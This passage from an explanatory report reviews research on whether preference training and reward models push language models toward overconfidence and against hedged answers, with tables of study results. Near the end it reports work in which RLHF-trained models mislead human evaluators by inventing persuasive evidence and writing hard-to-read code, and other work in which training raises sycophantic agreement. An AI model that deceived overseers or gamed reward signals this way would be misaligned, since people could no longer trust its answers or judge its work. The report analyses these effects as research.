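Ferrara and colleagues avoided part of that problem by planting a bias of known size in preference data, though the bias concerned names rather than confidence. They took pairs of AI answers from a public dataset and signed most of them with first names that suggest a woman or a man, and a Black or a white person. Sixty simulated raters then chose between the answers, based partly on quality scores from GPT-4 and partly on the names.

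Most of the simulated raters leaned towards women's names and Black-coded names, though a third leaned against Black-coded names. When two answers differed only in the name, the raters chose the one with the woman's name about 72% of the time and the one with the Black-coded name about 67% of the time. The researchers then trained two models on these choices using DPO (β = 0.1) and measured the probability each model gave to each kind of name when signing an answer.

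| Model | Names | Before | After DPO | After BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Women's | 49.8% | 96.4% | 54.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Black-coded | 51.7% | 99.1% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Women's | 46.5% | 96.7% | 49.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Black-coded | 52.1% | 98.6% | 55.5% |

The trained models almost always followed a preference that had decided about seven in ten otherwise equal comparisons, but the change was still smaller than the formula predicts. For the smaller model, the odds of a woman's name should have risen about 13,000-fold but rose 27-fold. The odds of a Black-coded name should have risen about 1,100-fold but rose about 100-fold. On the logarithmic scale that the formula uses, the increase was roughly a third of the predicted size for women's names and two-thirds for Black-coded ones.

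If hedging behaved the same way, a rate of 30% would fall to between 12% and 19%, instead of 6.6%, at a β of 0.1. This is a rough guide at best, because a signature is a single choice at a fixed place in the answer, while a hedge can appear anywhere and changes what the sentence around it claims.

The results for real raters were less uniform. Ferrara and colleagues also trained models on MultiPref, a dataset of choices made by people. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, people chose it 73% of the time. They chose answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text, over unformatted ones almost exactly as often. DPO lengthened the smaller model's average answer from 289 to 385 tokens. But the share of its answers with formatting, adjusted for length, rose only from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between training runs.

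The preference for formatting had still entered the reward signal. The trained model's implicit reward predicted raters' choices 6.6 percentage points better when the two answers differed in formatting than when they didn't. For length, the difference was 12.6 points. A bias can therefore enter the reward signal without visibly changing what a model writes.

One possible reason is that a model may learn slowly about a difference between answers when few of its training pairs contain that difference. In MultiPref, 59% of the judgements compared answers that differed in length by the researchers' definition, but only 26% compared a formatted answer with an unformatted one. Hedges appeared in only about 5% of the texts that Zhou and colleagues examined. If hedges occurred independently in the two texts of a pair, about 9% of pairs would have a hedge in one text but not the other.

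The paper's method, BA-DPO, adds a number to the training formula for how much raters favour a feature the developer has specified. A choice that agrees with this bias then has less effect on the model, while a choice that goes against it has more. The method removed 81% to 95% of the shift in names and about half of the added length in MultiPref.

However, the developer has to decide that the preference is a bias. Ferrara and colleagues prove that raters' choices reveal how their biases differ, but not the level of bias they all share. If every rater marks hedges down equally, the data fit equally well whether the raters are biased or hedged answers really are worse. Distinguishing between these explanations takes outside evidence, such as a check of whether the answers were right, rather than more choices of the same kind.

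### How reward models score hedges

Zhou and colleagues looked for the penalty in a public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. The model's training data included the four datasets in which they had counted hedges and strengtheners, so their results allow a rough comparison between what raters chose and what the model learned. They collected 183 scores from the model for questions about capitals, with each question followed by one of about 30 openings.

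| Opening | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 |
| With a strengthener | 0.82 |
| With a hedge | −1.86 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings predicts that raters would choose the plain opening 99.7% of the time. In the data, they chose plain texts about 54.5% of the time.

The two figures measure different things, which may explain much of the discrepancy. The openings contained no answer, so the reward model was scoring fragments, although it had been trained on complete texts. The counts covered hedges anywhere in a text, and one "perhaps" in a long summary may hardly affect a rater's choice. An answer that begins with "I'm not sure" may also be more likely to leave the question unanswered, and the reward model could have learned to associate the two. The test is good evidence that this reward model scored hedged openings low, but it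 doesn't reliably measure the penalty on complete answers.

Relative to plain texts, raters had marked down strengtheners as much as hedges, but the reward model penalized hedges far more than strengtheners. Training a model against it would reward dropping "I'm not sure" and, to a lesser extent, "I'm certain", which would leave mostly plain statements.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested newer reward models on answers that included the content. It sets out how an unbiased reward model should rank them. For the capital of Vanuatu, the order from best to worst would be:

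1. It's Port Vila.
2. I'm not sure, maybe it's Port Vila.
3. I'm not sure, maybe it's Luganville.
4. It's Luganville.

A hedge should lower the score of a right answer and raise the score of a wrong one. A fixed penalty for hedging can't do both, because it scores the wrong answer "It's Luganville" above a hedged version of it. All the reward models in the study gave wrong answers significantly higher scores when they had no hedge. Their accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer contained a hedge. These comparisons changed the wording but not the answer, so vagueness or refusals in the hedged answers can't easily explain the result.

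### Confidence scores that raters seldom saw

Leng and colleagues found a related bias in how reward models treat numerical confidence scores. They used RewardBench, a public collection of requests that each come with a chosen and a rejected answer. In three of their four conditions, they added an instruction to state confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 and attached a random score to each answer. High scores ranged from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3.

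| Condition | Answers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Chosen and rejected answers, without scores | The chosen answer usually won |
| Confidence reversed | Chosen answer with a low score, rejected answer with a high score | The rejected answer won much more often than before |
| Chosen with confidence | The same chosen answer with a high and a low score | The high score usually won |
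| Rejected with confidence | The same rejected answer with a high and a low score | The high score usually won |

The table shows results for ArmoRM, a separate reward model, and for the implicit reward of Tulu 2, a model trained with DPO. Other reward models the researchers tested showed the same bias to varying degrees.

A reward model may reasonably favour a high confidence score on a chosen answer, since a good answer deserves confidence. The comparisons of rejected answers are more revealing, because a calibrated reward model should often favour the low score there. But a rejected answer is only worse than the alternative, and it can still be good. One rejected answer in the paper gives sensible advice on detailing a car by washing, polishing and waxing it, and a confidence of 2 out of 10 would be too low for it. Favouring the high score is harder to defend when the rejected answer is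 plainly wrong.

The reward models can't simply have copied this bias from raters. Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets generally contain neither requests for confidence scores nor answers that state them, so raters had little opportunity to choose "Confidence: 9" over "Confidence: 2". The experiment shows that the reward signal contains a bias, but not where the bias came from.

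Raters could still be an indirect source of the reward model's preference for confidence. The language model behind a reward model has already learned that "Confidence: 2" and "I'm not sure" have related meanings. If preference data train the reward model to score "I'm not sure" low, it may score "Confidence: 2" low as well.

The bias might also predate the preference data. In ordinary text, low ratings tend to accompany bad films and faulty products, so a language model may already associate a low number with poor quality. Hedged answers also tend to be wrong more often, and if a reward model used that pattern, the random scores in this experiment would have misled it.

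When Leng and colleagues removed the instruction about confidence, the bias became weaker but kept its direction. The instruction explains what the number means, so the weakening suggests the reward models were responding at least partly to stated confidence and not just to large numbers. A more direct test would replace "Confidence: 2" with an irrelevant label such as "Page: 2". Testing the same language model before and after training on preference data would show how much of the bias those data added.

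Developers can also write a penalty on hedges into the reward. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training models to caption images, in which each caption is allowed a certain number of uncertain phrases, with more for longer captions. Every further hedge multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges reduce it by 39%. This is meant to stop models from gaming the judge that scores the captions by hedging systematically. Once the allowance runs out, the reward favours plain statements, even though nobody's taste for confidence is involved.

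### AI judges in place of raters

A bias against hedges can also enter the preference data when a language model rates the answers instead of people. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* measured this bias in five AI judges. Like the nine people in the small EMBER test, the judges were given the correct answer when deciding whether another model's answer was right. GPT-4o added the strengtheners and hedges, and people then checked that the wording was natural.

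The table shows how often each judge gave the right verdict on GPT-4's answers, 844 of which were correct and 156 wrong.

| Judge | Correct, plain | Correct, with a strengthener | Correct, with a hedge | Wrong, plain | Wrong, with a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
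| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of the correct answers when they were plain but only 73.7% when they contained a hedge. It also rejected more of the wrong answers when they were hedged, because a hedge made it more likely to reject any answer, right or wrong. Its overall accuracy fell from 91% to 76%. Hedges barely affected the people in the small test.

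The effect varied widely. GPT-4 Turbo was slightly more likely to accept these answers, right or wrong, when they contained a hedge. Hedges lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on correct answers by only 6.6 points when the answers came from Newbing, Microsoft's chatbot, instead of GPT-4. The paper concludes that more capable judges resist such wording better. The two Llama models fit this conclusion, but GPT-4o did much worse here than the older GPT-4 Turbo.

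GPT-4o did better in a second test, where judges chose between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction, the kind of comparison that produces preference data. It chose the correct response 93.3% of the time when both were plain, and 88.3% when only the correct one contained a hedge. Llama 3 8B's rate fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, so it chose the wrong response more often than the right one. When the wrong response contained a strengthener, Llama 3 8B chose the hedged correct one 52.2% of the time. Hedged responses thus did worse against plain wording than against strengtheners, which is consistent with the scores from the OpenAssistant reward model.

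The bias against hedged answers can be large when neither answer is clearly wrong. In one test, Llama 3 70B compared a stronger GPT model's answers with a weaker one's, without the requirement that exactly one answer be correct. The stronger model won 58.6% of the comparisons when neither model's answers contained hedges or expressions of certainty, but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to its answers.

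In Bradley-Terry terms, that drop corresponds to a penalty of about 1.6, almost nine times the 0.18 from the human preference data. The comparison is loose, because the human data include many kinds of text and nobody added the hedges deliberately, but it suggests that replacing human raters with an AI judge could strengthen the bias. The same judge can also behave very differently from one task to another. Llama 3 70B accepted 91.8% of hedged correct answers when it could compare them with a reference.

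All five judges date from 2024 or earlier, and there is little evidence on newer ones. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had language models score job interview answers. Every model scored hedged answers lower, with an average of 2.610 against 3.276 for confident ones. But an interviewer may have reasons to value a confident manner, so marking down a hedged answer is less clearly an error than rejecting a correct fact.

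Judges that reason before they decide might be less easily swayed. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that reasoning made judges more consistent when faced with six biases, including biases towards longer answers and answers in a particular position, but none of them concerned hedging.

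## Do models become more assertive after preference training?

Preference training can make a model state more confidence, but in the best-controlled experiment, ordinary preference training raised stated confidence by only about one percentage point. The models were already overconfident before this training. Their stated confidence rose almost to the maximum when they were also asked during training how sure they were and an ordinary reward model scored their replies. Using a retrained reward model prevented this rise. These results cover only the confidence numbers that models give when asked, and the evidence about their tone in everyday answers is weaker.

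### Different models

In the hidden-instruction experiment, Llama 2 sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at equal quality. Meta trained Llama 2 with RLHF on a large amount of preference data, and Hosking and colleagues suggest that this raised its assertiveness even more than its quality. They call the evidence preliminary because the two models' training isn't directly comparable. The models also differed in size, since Llama 2 had 13 billion parameters and Command had 52 billion.

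One table in the paper labels Command "No RLHF", but Cohere had fine-tuned it on raters' preference scores too. According to Hosking and colleagues, the main difference is that Llama 2's training was on-policy, meaning the model kept generating new answers for the reward model to score. The comparison is therefore between two ways of training on raters' judgements, and it can't show how either model would have sounded without that training.

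Llama 2 also followed style instructions more closely, so some of its assertiveness may come from that. Without a style instruction, it answered a question about how to make sloe gin by warning that making it at home might be illegal and pointing to products on the market. Command gave a recipe. Llama 2 wrote that it was "delighted" to explain the process only when it was instructed to be authoritative.

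### Successive versions of one model

Zhou and colleagues compared versions of the same model family, using prompts that asked for an answer and an expression of certainty. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the raw language model and the instruction-tuned version used more hedges than strengtheners, while the RLHF version used more strengtheners than hedges. The raw Llama 2 models also used more hedges, and the finished ones used more strengtheners, except for the smallest, which still used more hedges.

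The comparison between the instruction-tuned and RLHF models in the GPT-3 family is the most informative, because it leaves out the effect of learning to follow instructions. But OpenAI did not release these models as a controlled experiment, and they may have differed in other ways. Zhou and colleagues also don't report accuracy for each stage, so the shift towards strengtheners is evidence of greater assertiveness but not of overconfidence.

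The prompts may explain why models shifted towards strengtheners, even though raters in the public preference data didn't favour them. A model trained on a reward like OpenAssistant's would normally do best with a plain statement, but these prompts asked it to express its certainty. That left strengtheners and hedges, and OpenAssistant's reward model scored strengtheners higher.

Counting only strengtheners and hedges also leaves out a large group of phrases. Across the nine finished models that Zhou and colleagues tested, 57% of answers to the longer prompts expressed some degree of confidence. Strengtheners appeared in 20% and hedges in 14%, so at least 23% contained only wording between the two. People varied greatly in whether they relied on such phrases.

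Asking models to explain their reasoning step by step produced such wording in 16% of answers, compared with 5% for an ordinary request. These figures are a poor guide to how often assistants hedge today. The models date from 2023, and the ordinary request was a multiple-choice question ending with "Answer:", which encourages a single-letter answer. Assistants have more room to hedge in conversation. The figures also don't count how often a model declined to answer.

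### Calibration before and after training

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that RLHF can harm calibration, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report found the same a year later. Both findings concerned the network's internal probabilities. A common explanation is that training concentrates probability on fewer answers. The finding is still widely cited. For example, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the GPT-4 report for its statement that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

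Newer open models show a similar pattern. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense compared the raw and finished versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They measured the probability each model assigned to each option in multiple-choice questions covering 57 subjects. Average accuracy rose from 68% in the raw models to 72% in the finished ones, while the average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.06 to 0.19. Putting the questions in the chat format that assistants normally use raised the ECE further, to 0.22.

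The size of the change varied widely. In the chat format, ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for the larger Llama model and from 0.06 to 0.42 for the smaller Gemma model. When the researchers asked for confidence as a percentage instead, even the raw models were poorly calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.39, and the finished models in the chat format were worse, at 0.61. As with Llama 2, these comparisons can't separate the effects of preference training from those of instruction tuning.

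Tülu 3 is an open model family with a published version for every training stage, which allows a finer comparison. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracks how often the version based on Llama 3.1 8B gave a wrong answer with high internal confidence. After the last stage the rate was 3.83%, which is 13.7 times the raw model's rate and 37% above the rate after DPO. This implies rates of about 0.3% in the raw model and 2.8% after DPO. Most of the increase therefore came during instruction tuning and DPO together, and the rest came during reinforcement learning with automatic checks, which involves no raters.

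Even a clear increase in assertiveness after DPO would not prove that raters caused it. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that DPO worsened calibration even though the preference pairs came from correct labels, not raters. Results also depend on when researchers measure confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning left a model's confidence poorly calibrated before it reasoned about a question, but made its confidence after reasoning the most useful for identifying reliable answers.

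### Models' confidence in their own answers

Finished models are also more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question with one of the four options given as the answer, either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. They then asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The six open models were, on average, 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the answer was in their own turn, depending on how confidence was measured. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points.

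Only one option can be right, so a model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. The average total ranged from 135% to 243% when the answers came from the user, and from 198% to 315% when they seemed to come from the model. Sycophancy would predict the opposite, since a sycophantic model should be more confident in the user's answers.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed every option in the model's turn, including the three wrong ones, so the models had not chosen most of these answers. Consistency with an earlier choice therefore can't fully explain the effect. The two versions of the question also differed slightly in wording, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other. The experiment did not compare models before and after preference training, so it doesn't show what causes the effect.

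### An experiment with five kinds of training

Leng and colleagues first compared published models before and after preference training. They had each model answer questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and rate its confidence from 0 to 10. The instruction-tuned models used a range of scores, while the preference-trained versions mostly gave scores near 10. This was true of both a Llama 3 model trained with RLHF and a Tulu 2 model trained with DPO.

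They then trained models themselves so that they could change one part of the process at a time. They started with instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion), and trained them on 20,480 requests using proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF. In three of the five conditions, a quarter of the single-turn requests also included an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10.

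| Condition | Asks for confidence during training | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| SFT (instruction tuning only) | No | None |
| PPO | No | Ordinary reward model |
| PPO with confidence questions | Yes | Ordinary reward model, which sees the stated confidence |
| PPO-M | Yes | Reward model retrained to judge confidence |
| PPO-C | Yes | Ordinary reward model, which sees only the answer, plus an adjustment for confidence |

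Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimizes −log P, where P is the probability that the model gives to each example answer, and uses no reward. Ordinary PPO uses a reward model trained on preference data with the Bradley-Terry loss described earlier. PPO with confidence questions uses the same reward model to score the answer and the stated confidence together.

For PPO-M, the researchers attached random confidence scores to the answers in a set of preference pairs, as in their test of reward models, so that each answer appeared once with a high score and once with a low one. They then trained the reward model further with this loss:

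−log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

R is the reward and σ is the logistic function. The first term is small when the reward model gives a higher reward to high confidence on the chosen answer, and the second is small when it gives a higher reward to low confidence on the rejected one. A reward model that ignores confidence has a loss of 1.39. One that gives high confidence two extra points on both answers does worse, with a loss of 2.25. If it instead adds two points for high confidence on the chosen answer and subtracts two for high confidence on the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.25.

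PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the calculation. The researchers remove the confidence score from the reply, let the reward model score the rest, and compute

reward = r + 2 × (r − Δ) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the answer alone, Δ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula simplifies to Δ + 2s(r − Δ), so higher confidence raises the reward for an above-average answer and lowers it for a below-average one. At zero confidence, the reward is Δ regardless of the answer's score. At full confidence, the reward is twice as far from Δ as the score is. If the average is 1 and an answer scores 2, the reward is 2.8 at a confidence of 0.9 and 1.4 at a confidence of 0.2. If the answer scores 0, the rewards are −0.8 and 0.6, respectively.

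Neither method requires knowing which answers are correct. PPO-M treats the chosen answer as deserving confidence, and PPO-C relies on the reward model's score. They also don't directly reward accurate confidence ratings. Under PPO-C, a model earns the most reward by stating 10 when its expected score is above average and 0 when it is below, so a 7 is never the best choice. PPO-M distinguishes only high confidence ratings from low ones.

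### Why calibration can improve while confidence rises

The table shows the ECE for Llama 3 when it answered without writing out its reasoning. GSM8K contains school math problems, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and Professional Knowledge combines four professional subjects.

| Dataset | SFT | PPO | PPO with confidence questions | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 |
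| SciQ (science) | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Object Counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
| Professional Knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.332 |

In these figures, ordinary PPO lowered the ECE on four of the six datasets compared with SFT, which doesn't fit Leng and colleagues' statement that it worsened calibration. Their statement fits Mistral better, because PPO raised the ECE on five of six datasets when that model answered directly, but by less than 0.02 each time.

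A model's ECE can improve without its confidence falling. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding the ECE to the accuracy gives the average confidence. The next table calculates average confidence this way for Llama 3 on CommonsenseQA.

| Condition | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 71.8% | 0.208 | 92.6% |
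| PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 93.7% |
| PPO with confidence questions | 77.5% | 0.222 | 99.7% |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 89.1% |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 81.6% |

Ordinary PPO raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points and confidence by only 1.1, so the gap between them shrank. The last column is an upper limit, because the true average is lower if the model was underconfident in some bins. Such underconfidence is most likely for PPO-C, where confidence and accuracy were close.

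The same calculation suggests that ordinary PPO raised stated confidence on all six datasets for both models. The increases averaged 1.1 points and ranged from almost nothing to 1.8. Before preference training, Llama 3 already stated about 93% confidence on CommonsenseQA while getting 72% of the questions right, so there was little room for a larger increase. Most of its overconfidence must have come from earlier training.

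Accuracy can have a much larger effect. When Llama 3 reasoned step by step on GSM8K, PPO raised its accuracy from 55% to 74% and cut its ECE from 0.437 to 0.257. Its implied confidence still rose, from 98.5% to 99.6%. A user of the PPO model would have been misled less often, but only because the model made fewer mistakes.

### Changing only the reward model

The strongest evidence comes from comparing PPO-M with PPO that also included confidence questions. Both started with the same model and used the same requests, including those that asked for confidence, but they used different reward models. On CommonsenseQA, the ECE was 0.222 with the ordinary reward model and 0.121 with the retrained one, while accuracy was nearly the same. When the models answered directly, PPO-M also had the lower ECE on the other five datasets, and on all six with Mistral.

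With the ordinary reward model, Llama 3's implied confidence was between 98.8% and 100% on every dataset. It apparently gave every answer on GSM8K and Object Counting the maximum confidence score, although it got only 10% of the GSM8K answers and 50% of the Object Counting answers right. One would expect this if the reward model gives higher rewards to high confidence scores regardless of the answer. Confidence rose far less when PPO used the same reward model without confidence questions, which left almost no stated confidence to reward.

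The contrast shows that the way a reward model scores confidence can change the confidence levels a trained model gives when asked for a number. This supports the last step of the claim, that the reward affects the model, but it doesn't show that the reward model learned its bias from raters, who seldom saw such numbers. The researchers didn't count hedges or strengtheners in ordinary answers, so the effect on tone is untested.

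PPO-M and PPO-C mainly lowered confidence across all answers and did little to show users which ones to doubt. After SFT, Llama 3's stated confidence on CommonsenseQA was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 59% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure was 51% after PPO with confidence questions, 56% after PPO-M and 58% after PPO-C. PPO-C had a low ECE because its confidence was close to its average accuracy, even though that confidence was barely better than chance at identifying errors.

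The changes cost little on two tests of general ability. MT-Bench consists of 80 conversations with several turns, and Arena-Hard of 500 technical requests.

| Condition | Llama 3, MT-Bench | Llama 3, Arena-Hard | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.34 | 10.0 | 7.65 | 9.2 |
| PPO | 8.00 | 14.6 | 7.84 | 10.5 |
| PPO with confidence questions | 7.81 | 13.4 | 7.83 | 11.7 |
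| PPO-M | 8.05 | 14.1 | 7.95 | 9.9 |
| PPO-C | 7.87 | 13.7 | 7.92 | 11.4 |

For both models, PPO-M scored slightly above ordinary PPO on MT-Bench and slightly below it on Arena-Hard. Leng and colleagues found that MT-Bench scores tended to fall as the share of training requests with the confidence instruction grew, probably because the requests became less varied.

### The same correction for DPO

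Leng and colleagues also adapted PPO-M to DPO. Their version, CDPO, adds PPO-M's two confidence terms to the usual DPO loss, calculated with the implicit reward and multiplied by a weight. They applied it to a Mistral model that had already been through DPO. For comparison, they trained the same model further with ordinary DPO on the same pairs, without confidence scores.

On CommonsenseQA with direct answers, the ECE was 0.163 before preference training, 0.177 after the original DPO, 0.116 after further ordinary DPO and 0.051 after CDPO. Arena-Hard scores rose from 13.4 after the original DPO to 14.3 with further ordinary DPO and 15.9 with CDPO. On SciQ with direct answers, CDPO's ECE was 0.097, higher than the 0.085 after the original DPO and the 0.015 after further ordinary DPO, although the researchers write that CDPO had a consistently lower ECE than the other methods across all six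 datasets. CDPO was still best at distinguishing right from wrong answers on SciQ, scoring 72%, compared with 58% after the original DPO and 52% after further ordinary DPO.

The extra round of ordinary DPO shows that preference training does not always increase confidence. It lowered the ECE on all six datasets, and the implied confidence fell by about 5 to 8 points. The new pairs contained no confidence scores, so the training must have changed stated confidence indirectly. Leng and colleagues had selected pairs in which the chosen answer was clearly better than the rejected one, which may have helped, but they did not test this. The effect on confidence evidently depends on the preference data.

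### Rewarding agreement and certainty

A reward can explicitly favour confident wording. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to agree with users' wrong answers. A reply earned 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 for contradicting the user and earned 0.2 for hedging. Words that signal certainty could add up to 0.5 more. Sahoo then measured the model's internal probabilities on 1,000 multiple-choice questions.

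Calibration worsened slightly after the sycophancy training, as predicted. Despite the word "collapse" in the paper's title, Sahoo reports that the change was not statistically significant. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 after instruction tuning on correct trivia answers and 0.103 after the sycophancy training (p = 0.38 compared with the original). Accuracy stayed at about 55%.

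The training may have been too weak to have much effect. It lasted 750 steps with a penalty for drifting from the original model, and in an earlier check the original model had corrected the user's error in two of three sample conversations. The measure may also have missed a change in wording, which matters most because it is all readers see. A model can learn to write "definitely" more often while its internal probabilities stay the same.

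Preference training can increase sycophancy even without human raters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through later reinforcement learning. Most of the effect seems to come from pairs in which a large model wrote the chosen answer and a small model wrote the rejected one. Training on these pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on pairs judged by a GPT model. Sycophancy is different from assertiveness, but this finding is a reason not to blame raters for every change that appears at the preference stage.

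### Do wrong answers become more convincing?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues measured how well people could detect a model's errors before and after training. They used a programming task and questions about long stories. For each question, the model chose one of two answers and argued for it, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which was right, with access to the story. For the questions, one reward model was trained on earlier judgements of such arguments and another on general Arena votes. For programming, the reward depended on whether the code passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how evaluators tended to check it.

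The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong answers. To make the comparison fair, it includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model from Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

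Evaluators were still careful after the models were trained. They used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the programs. But more evaluators were 100% confident that the model's wrong answers about the stories were right. The trained story model invented more persuasive evidence and contradicted itself less often, and the trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often.

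The story results have a serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the training code cut the stories to a small fraction of their length. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given none of the story. A model trained this way can earn a higher reward by sounding more plausible, but not by being right more often.

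Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Arena reward model, using full stories, the newer Llama 3.1 and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy barely improved. Full access to the stories therefore accounted for most of the gain. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, so the more accurate model could still be more convincing when it is wrong.

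*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers defending their design. They argue that shortening long texts is common in training and that withholding the story imitates raters who have no time to check it. On that reading, the experiment shows what happens when none of the people supplying the reward can tell which answer is right. A rater who doesn't know Vanuatu's capital is in a similar position, but can still look it up.

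The programming results are less vulnerable. Although the training code shortened about a third of the problems, Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if its flaws explained most of the effect. But the reward came from automatic tests, not raters' choices, and the programs fooled people by passing their tests and being hard to read rather than by sounding confident.

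## What else could make assistants sound sure?

Several parts of an assistant's training and testing could make it overconfident even if no rater preferred confident answers. The clearest case is reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, which raised one model's stated confidence to about 100% without any preference data. But these other causes mostly discourage admitting ignorance or raise stated confidence numbers. Few of them directly reward dropping "maybe" from "maybe it's Port Vila", as raters who dislike hedges would.

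### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare the models to students who guess in an exam. Suppose an assistant is unsure of the capital of Vanuatu, and its best guess has a probability p of being right. The guess scores p points on average and "I don't know" scores none, so guessing is the better strategy even if p is only 1%.

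A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, the average score of a guess is

p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L).

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above | Average score of a guess with a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

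Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth may give a little. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between training data, methods and model versions, so a benchmark can influence a model even though it doesn't train it directly. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* adds that benchmarks generally don't measure calibration, so nothing offsets the incentive to guess.

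Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, showed how this incentive could affect a developer's decision. They gave four leading models 4,326 short factual questions. To reduce errors, they had each model answer twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The published scores imply that this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of the questions, but also cut its right answers from 49% to 42%. Accuracy fell for the other three models too, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change.

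The experiment shows that common tests reward guessing, but it doesn't show how much this has shaped any assistant. Scoring also doesn't fully explain the guessing. In another condition, the researchers told the models that abstaining would earn 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer, which is equivalent to a penalty of three or nine points for a wrong answer. The models abstained more often, but all four still did worse than if they had abstained on every question, so they evidently overestimated how often they were right.

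Right-or-wrong grading penalizes abstaining more than hedging. If the right answer is Port Vila, a grader who checks only the city gives full marks to "I'm not sure, maybe it's Port Vila" and none to "I don't know". Grading can therefore explain why assistants guess instead of declining to answer, but it less easily explains why they would leave out "maybe". If abstentions became rarer during a model's development while hedged answers stayed as common, that would be evidence that grading, rather than raters, caused the change. The difference between abstaining and hedging is less clear with AI graders, since some, such as GPT-4o in the EMBER test, reject many right answers that contain a hedge.

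### Training on automatically checked answers

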